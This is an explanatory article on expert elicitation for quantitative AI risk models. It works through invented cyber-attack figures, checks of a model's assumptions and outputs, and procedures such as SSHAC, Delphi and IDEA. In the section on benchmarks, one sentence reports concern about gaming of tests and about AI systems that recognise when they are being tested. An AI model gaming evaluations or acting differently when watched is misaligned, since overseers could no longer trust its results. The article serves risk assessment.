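# Expert elicitation about AI risk: reviewing a model's assumptions, and what the review can establish

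## What is an AI risk model, and why are experts asked about it?

An AI risk model is an explicit account of how an AI system could contribute to harm, with a number or range for each part. Analysts build one by choosing a scenario, breaking it into the steps that must happen for harm to occur, estimating each step, and combining the estimates into a figure such as expected damage per year. The approach comes from safety engineering, and nuclear and aviation regulators have relied on it for decades. It is new in AI, where there are still too few recorded events to estimate most of the numbers from data. Analysts therefore ask experts for their judgement, usually as probabilities and under a documented procedure. This practice is called expert elicitation.

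The word "model" causes some confusion because researchers also use it for the AI system itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, always uses "risk model" for the calculation, which avoids this confusion.

### The parts of a risk model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as a combination of scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps that lead from a hazard (a source of risk, such as a dangerous capability) to a harm (the damage people suffer). Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. A complete picture of the risk requires the scenario as well as the estimates, and without the estimates it is hard to compare one risk with another.

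The research organisation SaferAI has published the most detailed recipe so far, and has used it to build nine models of AI-assisted cyber attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a scenario by its actor, its target and its vector, meaning the type of attack. Their lists of cyber actors, targets and vectors yield 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones, such as an amateur hacker attacking a well-guarded defence network, and keep a small set that past incidents and the likely effects of AI make worth modelling. For each scenario that survives they estimate four factors:

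- the number of actors who carry out this type of attack;
- the number of attempts each actor makes in a year;
- the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds;
- the damage from each successful attack.

Multiplying these four numbers, called parameters, gives the model's output, which is the expected yearly damage. An assumption is anything the risk model takes as given, including the parameters, the choice of steps, how the steps depend on each other, and the limits of the scenario.

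Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of attack five times a year. A group must complete four steps for an attack to succeed, and each successful attack causes $2m of damage. Suppose also that AI assistance lets each group make eight attempts a year and makes the first step easier.

| | Without AI assistance | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 200 |
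| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of success, step 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Chance of success, step 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success, step 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance of success, step 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that all four succeed | 0.084 | 0.112 |
| Successful attacks per year | 84 | about 179 |
| Damage per success | $2m | $2m |
| Expected yearly damage | $168m | about $358m |

The left-hand column is the baseline, the risk without AI assistance. The difference between the columns, about $190m a year, is the uplift. More attempts alone would have raised the damage to about $269m, and the easier first step alone would have raised it to $224m. Those two increases add up to $157m. The remaining $34m or so comes from the easier first step making the extra attempts more likely to succeed too.

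Several assumptions in the table are easy to miss because they look like arithmetic. Multiplying the four chances is correct only if each is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded. The number of groups stays at 200 in both columns, although an easier attack could attract newcomers. With 300 groups, the right-hand total would be about $538m. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure how the number of actors changes with the chance of success.

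The four steps also form a single chain. If attackers have two independent routes to the same end, with chances p₁ and p₂ of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Two routes with a chance of 0.3 each therefore give 0.51. An analyst who overlooked one route would enter 0.3 for that step, and the total would be about three-fifths of what it should be.

Modellers have to judge how finely to divide an attack into steps. Small steps are easier to estimate individually, and they show where a defence would help most. But Murray and colleagues point out that specifying particular pathways always leaves others out, whereas an expert who answers a broad question ("will this attacker get in?") may have allowed for them without saying so. Experts can also picture different mechanisms behind the same narrow step, so their combined estimates may not describe any coherent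 attack. As a working rule, SaferAI keeps splitting steps until an expert could reasonably estimate each one, and stops earlier where good data exist on a step's result but not on its inner workings.

### Why nobody can look the numbers up

Analysts can estimate the baseline from base rates (how often an event has happened in the past), incident reports and case studies. The values with AI assistance are much harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues note how little data exists on harm directly tied to the use of AI. They make a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years at least limits how high the estimate can be.

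Better record-keeping would help, but only up to a point. Incident reports often confirm an attack without recording which tools the attackers used, and Jackson and colleagues observe that the common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution even where other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources. Once attackers use AI routinely, observers will struggle to find unassisted attacks to compare with assisted ones. AI systems also keep changing, which makes it hard to trace a rise in attacks to any particular level of capability.

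Researchers have many benchmark scores, which measure the share of a standard set of tasks that an AI system solves. A risk combines the likelihood of harm with its amount, so a rising score does not by itself show a rising risk. In the invented example, a benchmark of the right skill might bear on the move from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first step. But nobody could work out from the score alone how many groups exist, how often they try, how well their targets defend themselves or how much harm a success causes. Touzet and colleagues say that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, and that developers who publish only the scores have stopped before the output. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues also worried about tests on which AI systems already score near the maximum, about gaming, and about systems that recognise when someone is testing them.

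A benchmark can still serve as a key risk indicator, a measurement of an AI system that analysts use as indirect evidence for a parameter. To link the two, Murray and colleagues order a benchmark's tasks by difficulty, pick about five, and ask experts the same question about each: if this were the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten), what value would the parameter take? A new system's score then determines which answer applies. Because those answers are expert judgements, even a very precise benchmark score does not make the final estimate precise.

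### Ignorance, variation and calibration

A single figure such as $2m per successful attack leaves out two kinds of uncertainty. The first, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty, is variation between cases. Some successful attacks might cost $50,000 and others $40m, and they would still vary this much if analysts knew the average exactly. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance. The true average might be $1m or $4m, and nobody has the data to tell. More research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

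Touzet and colleagues argue that uncertainty about advanced AI comes largely from ignorance. The historical record is short, outside researchers often lack access to the systems, and developers produce those systems by fitting enormous numbers of internal values to data, so they have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. The ranges that Murray and colleagues collect for risk modelling reflect experts' ignorance of a parameter's average value and leave out how much that value varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues warn that their totals will probably be too low where a few extreme cases account for much of the damage, and they recommend modelling such cases separately.

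An expert's range is more trustworthy if the expert is well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the claims they are 70% confident in turn out to be true. Checking calibration requires known outcomes, which AI risk models mostly lack, so the nearest available substitute is the expert's calibration on other questions.

### Three jobs for experts

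"Asking the experts" about AI risk can mean any of three tasks, and their results support different conclusions.

An expert can supply a number. In the invented example, the organisers would describe the third step and ask how likely it is to succeed, without suggesting a figure. SaferAI gets its estimates of uplift this way, using the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate privately, discuss, and estimate again. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills.

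An expert can instead review someone else's assumption. The analyst presents the 0.7 with the reasoning behind it and asks whether it is reasonable. The reviewer can also object to things other than numerical estimates, such as a missing step or the decision to hold the groups at 200. SaferAI uses this approach for the baseline. At least one specialist in the field reviews each scenario in full, and the analysts revise it in response. Reviewing is presumably easier than estimating from scratch, but the reviewer starts from a figure and a scenario that someone else chose.

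Forecasting is a separate task in which someone predicts whether an observable event will happen by a given date, for instance whether investigators will record more than 150 successful attacks of this kind next year. The forecaster may use the risk model, or ignore it and extend last year's trend. Anyone can score the forecast when the year ends, which is rarely possible for an estimate of one step in a risk model.

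Experts need evidence for all of these tasks. Jackson and colleagues list expert judgement alongside experiments and historical records as a source of data for risk models, but add that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. Elicitation is thus a way of drawing on scattered and indirect evidence, and it will still produce a number when there is hardly any.

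### Where the practice comes from

Structured elicitation dates from the early Cold War. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher, working at the American research organisation RAND, wanted to forecast how technology would change warfare. They found that theory and extrapolation from past trends worked poorly, so they developed the Delphi method. Experts anonymously answered questions about the likelihood, frequency and intensity of possible enemy attacks, received feedback from the rest of the panel, and repeated the process until they agreed.

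The practice of breaking a disaster into steps came from engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees on a complex engineered system. A fault tree traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, while an event tree traces the sequences of events that could follow an initial mishap. Analysts gave each part a probability and combined the probabilities into an overall estimate. The four-step chain above is a very small event tree in which only one branch ends in harm.

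Nuclear analysts later used expert elicitation where they had few records of failures, and by 2016 the Commission had a white paper on the practical lessons of running it. Murray and colleagues cite that experience as a precedent for their own method. They also use aviation as an example of what quantifying risk makes possible. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

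The precedent applies only partly to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because they designed its components and know its operating conditions. General-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify these systems' failures as completely in advance. An expert on AI risk may therefore have to judge both whether the list of steps is complete and how likely each step is.

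### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Regulation has made the question more pressing. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which it describes as a voluntary tool for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories, and xAI signed only that chapter.

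Measure 3.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out signatories' duties on risk modelling. For each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, they must use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", build on the scenarios they have already developed, and take into account the information they have gathered. Measure 3.1 lists expert interviews and panels as one possible source of that information, alongside literature reviews, incident data and forecasts of general trends.

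Signatories must then estimate the probability and severity of harm. Measure 3.4 lets them choose the format, such as a probability distribution or a rating like "moderate". In their reports to the EU's AI Office, providers describe the results of their risk modelling and explain their assumptions about how people will use the AI model. Under Measure 1.1, providers also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts, and they must state their assumptions.

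Measure 3.3 does not specify a method or require an expert panel, and Jackson and colleagues found in 2026 that the field had no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. A company could therefore argue that it had done what it signed up to do whether it put every parameter before a panel of outside specialists or had its own staff write a careful scenario and rate it "moderate".

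## How does validating a model's assumptions differ from validating its outputs?

A company that has outside specialists review its risk model may then call the model validated. That could mean that someone checked the arithmetic, that experts found the assumptions reasonable, or that the results matched actual events. Specialists can help a great deal with the assumptions. But most AI risk models have few recorded events to compare their results with, and an expert's approval of the total risk estimate is a poor substitute for that comparison.

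### Three checks under one name

Researchers who build computer simulations have separate names for these checks. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines verification as making sure the computer program carries out the model correctly. In the invented example, a spreadsheet that left out the fourth step would give a baseline of $420m instead of $168m. Anyone with a calculator could find this error without knowing anything about cyber attacks.

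Validating a model's assumptions, or its conceptual model, means checking whether the theories behind it are correct and whether its structure, logic and causal links are reasonable for its purpose. Here, a reviewer would judge whether a single chain of four steps represents the attack fairly, and whether 0.7 is a reasonable probability for the third step. Validating the outputs, which Sargent calls operational validation, means checking whether the results are accurate enough for the model's purpose across all the conditions in which people intend to use it. An analyst would compare the $168m with the damage that unassisted attacks of this kind actually caused in a year.

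These checks are easy to confuse once a model exists as software. Nordstrom (2012), in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, observes that heavy reliance on computer codes has blurred the distinction between the code and the model. A thoroughly tested program can multiply seven numbers correctly even when the numbers themselves are wrong.

Sargent holds that a model's validity depends on its purpose. An analyst who wants to answer several questions with one model has to establish its validity for each of them, and should decide before building the model, or very early on, how accurate it must be. An estimate within a factor of two might be good enough for choosing between two defences, but not for deciding whether yearly damage exceeds a legal limit of $300m.

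Modellers have disagreed about whether a model's assumptions matter if its results are right. Sargent describes rationalists, who derive a model by logic from clearly stated assumptions, and empiricists, who want to test every assumption and outcome against data. A third school, which he calls positive economics, requires only correct outcomes, however the model produces them. In 1967 Naylor and Finger proposed combining all three by building the model from theory and general knowledge, testing its assumptions where possible, and comparing its results with the real system.

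Jackson and colleagues contrast AI risk with flood risk, where actuaries can check a model against flood records. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and people build the models partly to avoid them. For systems that nobody can observe, Sargent advises modellers to explore how the outputs change under many conditions, compare them with those of other models, and ask experts whether they look reasonable. He warns that very high confidence is usually not possible in such cases.

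### The argument that nobody can verify such a model

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, however much data they collect. They use "verification" to mean demonstrating that the model is true, which requires much more than Sargent's check on the program.

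Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because its premises contain everything relevant to the conclusion, whereas a groundwater model is open because it depends on incomplete measurements and on extra assumptions that the modeller needs to make it run. They illustrate the difference with someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because of a death in the family. The statement was an honest account of the speaker's plans, but it did not allow for every circumstance.

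When a model's prediction fails, the modeller knows that something is wrong but may not be able to tell which assumption is at fault. A successful prediction is even harder to interpret. If someone says they will stay home when it rains, finding them at home does not prove that it is raining, since they might have stayed in on a fine day too. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions succeed is the same mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent. Several different models could have produced the same prediction, and errors within one model can offset each other unnoticed. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that successful predictions can only confirm a model, meaning that they make it more probable. Numerous and varied successes confirm it more strongly, but confirmation is always partial.

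Oreskes and colleagues also draw practical evidence from hydrology, where modellers often adjust a model until it reproduces one part of the data and then test it on the rest. The model typically does badly on the test, so the modellers adjust it again, using the test data for fitting as well. Their paper also cites a review of five studies that went back to check such models' forecasts. None of the models had predicted accurately, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen how conditions would change. Five studies are a small sample, but they show that a model can fit past data well and still forecast poorly.

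Not all other modellers accepted the conclusion. Rykiel (1996) describes a literature on ecological models in which some authors considered validation essential and others thought it impossible. They also disagreed about whether a model could be validated or only shown to be invalid.

Part of the disagreement is about what "verification" means. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that modellers can carry out verification with high confidence, and that validation is the bottleneck. They use "verification" to mean checking the code and its numerical solution, and Oreskes and colleagues accept that such mathematical components may be verifiable.

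Sargent's definition of validity suggests a more substantial reply. He requires a model to be accurate enough for a stated use, which it can be even if some of its assumptions are false. Oreskes and colleagues had already considered a version of this reply from scientists assessing a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, who wanted models adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They also asked who decides what accuracy is acceptable, since a modeller who cannot meet a standard may propose a looser one. Sargent's advice to set the required accuracy at the start reduces that temptation, but someone still has to choose the figure.

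Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also applies to every empirical claim, so it gives no special reason to distrust AI risk models. These models warrant distrust because they have so little confirmation. Analysts may never get one clean test of a model of AI-assisted attacks, whereas anyone can check a tide table twice a day.

### What experts can know about each kind of assumption

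An AI risk model includes assumptions about its scope, its steps, how those steps depend on each other, the values of its parameters, and how benchmark scores relate to those values. Experts have much better grounds for judging some of these assumptions than others.

The scope is the set of attackers, targets, attack types and dates that the model covers. A specialist can judge whether the scenario resembles attacks they have seen and whether it omits an important group, but nobody can say what fraction of the whole risk it captures. Jackson and colleagues find no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and they suggest that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that have been common in the past, so it could miss unprecedented combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles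 with AI worms. They think this may be justified because novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but reviewers would need to judge that assumption too.

People who investigate attacks are well placed to review the steps because they can recognise a step that attackers do not need, or two steps that fail for the same reason. For example, if the 0.5 for the second step and the 0.7 for the third both allow for security staff spotting the intruder, the model counts one obstacle twice. Murray and colleagues advise modellers to avoid both faults. For simplicity, their own calculation does not allow for routes outside the model, although they acknowledge that doing so is important.

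Experts are likely to know the direction of a dependence but not its strength. A security specialist may be confident that groups skilled at breaking in are also good at hiding, but may never have had a reason to estimate how strong the link is. The number of possible dependences also grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45, and the seven in the invented example form 21. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say modellers can rarely justify. An AI system that is useful for writing malicious software is likely to be useful for evading detection too, so its release would probably raise several of the chances together, but in the invented example only the first one rises.

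An expert's knowledge of a parameter's value depends on what they have seen in their work. An insurer who pays claims has some basis for judging the $2m. An investigator of successful break-ins sees few attempts that failed early, so they probably know more about how attacks unfold than about how often they succeed. When such a reviewer approves 0.7, they may mean only that it is not absurd, and they might also have approved 0.5 or 0.8.

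Experts have the least evidence when they judge the link from a benchmark score to a parameter. Suppose the analyst claims that an AI system able to solve a certain exercise would raise the parameter for the first step from 0.6 to 0.8. A reviewer has to know what the exercise demands, what else a system that solves it could do, and what usually stops real attackers at that step. Jackson and colleagues note that most evaluations take place under controlled and simplified conditions, while real attackers face defenders who adapt. Touzet and colleagues list validated mappings from laboratory tests to real-world risk among the priorities for future work. Analysts can check part of the link directly. For example, Murray and colleagues assume that a system that solves a hard task will also solve all the easier ones, and analysts could test this against existing results.

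### Reasonable parts, wrong total

A model's output can be badly wrong even if experts have approved every assumption, because multiplying its seven factors also multiplies their errors. In the table below, every baseline figure in the model is 1.3 times its true value.

| | In the model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 154 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 3.8 |
| Chance of success, step 1 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
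| Chance of success, step 2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Chance of success, step 3 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| Chance of success, step 4 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Damage per success | $2m | $1.5m |
| Expected yearly damage | $168m | about $27m |

Few specialists could confidently reject 0.6 in favour of 0.46, so each entry might well pass review. But when seven entries are each about 1.3 times what they should be, their product is about 6.3 times what it should be. Even if each entry were only 10% too high, the product would be almost twice the correct value.

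The result is this bad because all the errors go the same way. If each factor were equally likely to be 1.3 times too high or 1.3 times too low, independently of the others, the errors would partly cancel. The total would be wrong by a factor of only 1.3 in about 55% of cases, and all seven factors would be too high in just one case in 128. But there are reasons to expect errors in the same direction. Reviewers who overrate the attackers will tend to accept figures that are too high for the attempts and for all four steps. The analysts may also have taken several figures from the same alarming report. A reviewer who sees one factor at a time cannot notice that the errors go the same way.

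If the same errors affected both columns of the original table, the true totals would be about $27m without AI assistance and $57m with it. The model's conclusion that AI roughly doubles the damage would still be correct, but its estimate of the uplift would be $190m when the true figure was about $30m.

The total can also be wrong when the experts have made no errors. The joint chance of 0.084 holds only if each step's chance is conditional on passing the earlier steps. Suppose the experts instead considered each step by itself, across all attempts. Of the 1,000 attempts a year, 600 would then be good enough to pass the first step, 500 the second, 700 the third and 400 the fourth. The same 400 attempts might pass all four, which would make the joint chance 0.4 and the yearly damage $800m. At the other extreme, the 1,800 failures might be spread so that every attempt fails at least one step,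 which would make the joint chance 0. The four figures are therefore compatible with any joint chance from 0 to 0.4.

A realistic case would probably lie between these extremes. Suppose skilled groups make half the attempts, with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 at the four steps, and unskilled groups make the other half, with chances of 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. These chances average to the four figures in the table. If the steps are independent within each type of group, skilled groups complete an attack about 45% of the time and unskilled groups 0.3% of the time. The joint chance is then about 0.23, and expected damage is $457m.

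By the fourth step, nearly all the remaining groups are skilled, so the model should use a probability of 0.67 for that step. An expert who said 0.4 would have been right about attempts in general. Reviewers can catch the mismatch only if the analyst writes the condition beside the number. Murray and colleagues also suggest adding a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, to the model and letting the steps depend on it.

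### Believable total, wrong parts

Errors can also cancel, as Oreskes and colleagues warned. Suppose the true chance of passing the first step is 0.9 rather than 0.6, and the true chance at the fourth is about 0.27 rather than 0.4. The baseline is still $168m, so a comparison with recorded damage would show a perfect match. But AI assistance now has little room to improve the first step. Even if it made success at that step certain, the total with AI would be about $299m instead of $358m. An analyst who relied on the match would report an uplift of $190m, when the true uplift is at most $131m.

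Experts who review an output usually don't even have recorded damage to compare it with. Sargent observes that specialists in a system usually know which way its outputs should move and often have a general idea of their size. That is reasonable to expect of fire officers, who have seen years of call-outs, but nobody has comparable experience of AI-assisted attacks. A reviewer who sees the $358m may only be able to compare it with a figure they already had in mind, perhaps from press coverage or an earlier report. One who expected $300m will approve it and one who expected $50m will object, and neither response is much evidence about the model.

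Revising the model in response to reviewers' objections can make this worse. If the analysts adjust the parameters until nobody objects, they have fitted the model to the reviewers' opinions, and the resulting agreement is not independent evidence for the model or the opinions. Whoever relies on the model bears the consequences. Sargent calls the probability of accepting an invalid model the model user's risk, and considers it extremely important to keep this probability small. Oreskes and colleagues point out that a model may confirm its users' biases, and think models are most useful for challenging existing views.

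### Comparing a direct estimate with the implied total

An expert's opinion of the total is more useful when the organisers use it to find faults in the parts. They ask the expert to estimate the total directly before showing the model's figures. After the expert has reviewed the parts, the organisers calculate the total that those parts imply and look for the source of any difference from the direct estimate.

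Suppose an expert accepts every figure in the AI-assistance column, but had earlier estimated the yearly damage at $90m. The organisers then ask for direct estimates of some intermediate quantities.

| | Implied by the parts | Expert's direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| Chance of passing steps 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chance of then passing steps 3 and 4 | 0.28 | 0.075 |
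| Successful attacks per year | 179 | 45 |
| Damage per success | $2m | $2m |
| Expected yearly damage | $358m | $90m |

The two totals differ by a factor of four, and almost all of the difference comes from the last two steps. The expert might explain that defenders who notice an intruder at the third step lock the systems needed for the fourth. In that case, the 0.4 applies to attempts in general, and the model should use about 0.11 for attempts that get that far. Or the expert might realise that the direct estimate of 45 was based on publicly reported attacks, and that perhaps three in four victims never report the attack. The direct estimate would then rise to 180 successful attacks, and the model would need no change.

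Neither an expert's direct estimate nor the figure calculated from the model's parts is automatically better. The direct estimate may reflect experience of routes to the outcome that the model leaves out, while working through the parts can remind the expert of something they had forgotten. The order of the questions matters because an expert who has already seen the parts may multiply them to produce the direct estimate, and the two figures will then agree even if the parts are wrong.

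Even when the two estimates are separate, a close match is limited evidence that they are right. Murray and colleagues compare the results of independent methods to build confidence in their own, but caution that both methods could be wrong. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing whole risk models built on different assumptions, since a disagreement can show which assumption matters most. They add that two models with very different figures for yearly damage may still rank the defences the same way. That would be enough to choose a defence, but a regulator enforcing a dollar limit would still need an accurate figure for total damage.

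## How is a session that reviews assumptions run, step by step?

The organisers of a review do most of their work before any expert speaks. An AI risk model may contain dozens of assumptions, the experts have little time to spare, and a vague question gets an answer that the analysts cannot use. A workable procedure has ten steps:

1. State the decision that the model will inform.
2. List the model's assumptions in a register, with the evidence for each.
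3. Work out which assumptions could change the decision, and choose those for review.
4. Recruit the panel, and a few other people to check how the review is run.
5. Send every expert the same evidence, including evidence against the model.
6. Train the experts in the model, the form of the questions and common errors of judgement.
7. Collect each expert's judgements and reasons in private, starting with a direct estimate of the total.
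8. Hold a facilitated discussion of the points on which they disagree.
9. Collect private judgements again.
10. Record the remaining dissent and every change to the model.

Much of the detail below comes from earthquake studies at nuclear sites, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long needed expert judgement about whole models. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes a process named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which designed it in the 1990s.

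### From the decision to a short list

Suppose a regulator will require extra safeguards on an AI system if expected yearly damage with AI assistance exceeds $300m. In the invented model, the expected damage is $358m. Because the model multiplies its seven parameters, lowering any one of them by about 16% would bring the total below the limit. Some parameters could plausibly be further wrong than others, so the analysts write down a plausible range for each and recalculate the total, changing one parameter at a time.

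| Parameter, with AI assistance | In the model | Plausible range | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 150 to 400 | $269m to $717m |
| Attempts per group per year | 8 | 6 to 10 | $269m to $448m |
| Chance of success, step 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.95 | $269m to $426m |
| Chance of success, step 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | $323m to $394m |
| Chance of success, step 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | $307m to $410m |
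| Chance of success, step 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | $90m to $448m |
| Damage per success | $2m | $1m to $4m | $179m to $717m |

Five of the ranges cross the $300m limit, so those five parameters go to the panel. Neither step 2 nor step 3 can change the decision alone, but if both were at the bottom of their ranges, the total would be about $276m, which is below the limit. Analysts should vary parameters together before they drop any from the review.

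Assumptions about the model's structure have no range of values to vary, so to test one, the analysts have to build the alternative and run the model again. For example, adding a second independent route past step 4, also with a chance of 0.4, would raise the chance for that step to 0.64 and the total to about $573m. The choice also depends on other considerations. The NRC decides how thorough an earthquake study needs to be by considering how much an issue affects the final result, how complex and uncertain it is, and how much specialists disagree about it.

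Reviewers should know which assumptions matter, but ideally not how close the total is to the limit. Otherwise, someone who thinks the safeguards are overdue might defend a figure because it keeps the total above $300m. The NRC suggests dividing early results by those of a base case, so that the experts see only ratios. Here, the analysts would tell the panel that varying the number of groups across its plausible range moves the output from 0.75 to 2 times the base case. This works better for large models than for small ones like this, where anyone who has all seven figures can quickly multiply them to get the total.

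### Two entries and the questions to ask

For each assumption, the register gives the evidence, the analysts' confidence in it, and what would overturn it. Jackson and colleagues count how to track assumptions among the open questions in AI risk modelling, so analysts have to design their own format. The two entries below and their evidence are invented.

| | Entry 3 | Entry 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The number of groups stays at 200 when AI assistance becomes available | An AI system that reliably solves a certain benchmark exercise raises the chance of success at step 1 from 0.6 to 0.8 |
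| Conditions | First 12 months after release | Existing groups; targets defended as they are today |
| Evidence | A police count of active groups | Benchmark scores; a small trial in which students used the system |
| Weakness of the evidence | The count predates AI assistance, so it cannot show newcomers | The students were not criminals, and nobody was defending the target |
| Analysts' confidence | Low | Moderate |
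| Effect on the output | 0.75 to 2 times the base case | 0.75 to 1.2 times the base case |
| What would overturn it | Investigators find many first-time attackers who relied on AI | A trial with realistic defences shows little improvement |
| Related entries | All four chances of success, since newcomers may be less skilled | Attempts per group; chances at steps 2 to 4 |

The row for related entries is there because correcting one entry alone can make the model worse. If a reviewer persuades the analysts to raise the number of groups and they change nothing else, the total rises in proportion. But the added groups might be beginners who rarely get past the second step, in which case most of that increase would be wrong.

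For entry 3, the organisers could ask each expert:

1. Before you see our figure, how many groups do you expect to make this kind of attack in the 12 months after release?
2. We assumed that the number would stay at 200. Do you accept this, accept it with a change, or reject it, or are you unable to judge?
3. What evidence is your answer based on?
4. What would have to be true for this to be wrong?
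5. If that were true, which other entries would you change?

The questions for entry 9 need to describe the step more closely:

1. At present, 60 of every 100 attempts get past step 1. How many would get past it with help from an AI system that can solve this exercise?
2. What stops real attackers at this step that the exercise leaves out?
3. We assumed 80. Do you accept this, accept it with a change, or reject it, or are you unable to judge?
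4. Would you also have accepted 65? Would you have accepted 90?
5. What would have to be true for this to be wrong?

In both lists, the expert gives a figure before seeing the analysts' figure, so that it doesn't influence the answer. The question about 65 and 90 shows whether the expert supports 80 in particular or would have accepted almost any figure near it. Experts also need the option to say they can't judge, because a panel includes different kinds of specialists, and someone who analyses malicious software may have no idea how many criminal groups exist.

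Asking "What would have to be true for this to be wrong?" is useful even when the reviewer accepts the assumption. An expert might accept the figure of 200 groups but answer that it would be wrong if existing groups started selling ready-made AI tools to people who could not attack before. The analysts then know to look for such sales.

### During the session

Everyone receives the evidence in the same form. The NRC expects a shared database that includes relevant unpublished reports, and it asks the organisers to invite the people who developed differing or controversial models. If one of them cannot attend, the leader of the expert team must make sure the team hears that person's views. For entry 9, the evidence would include the strongest available argument that the benchmark exercise does not resemble a real attack.

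Training covers the model, the difference between ignorance and variation, and the ways experts tend to misjudge uncertain quantities. According to the NRC, studies have found that the best way to counter such errors is to tell experts about them and encourage them to resist. In the NRC's own procedure, the leaders also press experts on whether their ranges are wide enough, ask for technical reasons when someone prefers a particular model, and ask them to name every assumption behind a judgement.

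After the first private round, the facilitator looks for the largest disagreements and tries to find out whether they are real. Suppose five experts answer the first question on entry 9 with 62, 65, 80, 85 and 90. The discussion shows that the expert who said 62 was picturing defences that companies plan to install next year. The entry concerns current defences, and this expert says 78 in the second private round. The expert who said 65 had understood the question and keeps her answer. She has investigated many failed attacks, and in her experience the groups failed at this step because they had no stolen password, which an AI system would not supply. The second-round answers are 78, 65, 80, 85 and 88.

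The average is about 0.79, which gives a total of $355m, almost the same as before. But with the dissenter's figure of 0.65, the total would be $291m, which is below the regulator's limit. If the analysts recorded only the average, readers would not see the one objection that could change the decision. The analysts should report both totals and her reason, then find out how often attackers at this step lack a password.

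Earthquake specialists have also found that some disagreements disappear once people explain themselves. NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describe a trial project in the south-eastern United States whose experts began with fairly different maps of where earthquakes originate. The facilitator's job included checking whether interpretations that looked different really were. The experts ended with a single map that, according to the NRC, incorporated all their opinions and was produced without coercion.

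The organisers should keep notes on the first round short. The NRC advises its teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail because people who have spent weeks documenting a position become reluctant to give it up. The final record, however, has to be complete enough for an outsider to reproduce the calculation, and has to give the reasons for leaving out any model that some specialists favour. When a team consults outside experts individually, the NRC also requires those experts to confirm in writing that the notes of the conversation are accurate. This would be a good rule for any company that says experts have approved its risk model.

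### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The private judgement and feedback steps come from a family of protocols that differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and who produces the final answer.

In a classic Delphi study, the experts are anonymous and never meet. They see each other's answers and reasons only in a summary between rounds. Anonymity prevents a senior or forceful person from dominating, and people on different continents can take part. But the experts cannot question each other directly. The expert who was thinking of next year's defences might have kept doing so for several rounds unless someone mentioned the defences in a written reason.

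The IDEA protocol, for which Hemming and colleagues published a practical guide in 2018, adds a discussion between two private rounds of answers. Its name stands for its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts see everyone's first answers, without names, before they discuss them, and the organisers combine the final answers with a formula. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. Murray and colleagues point out that IDEA has already been used in environmental risk assessment and political science.

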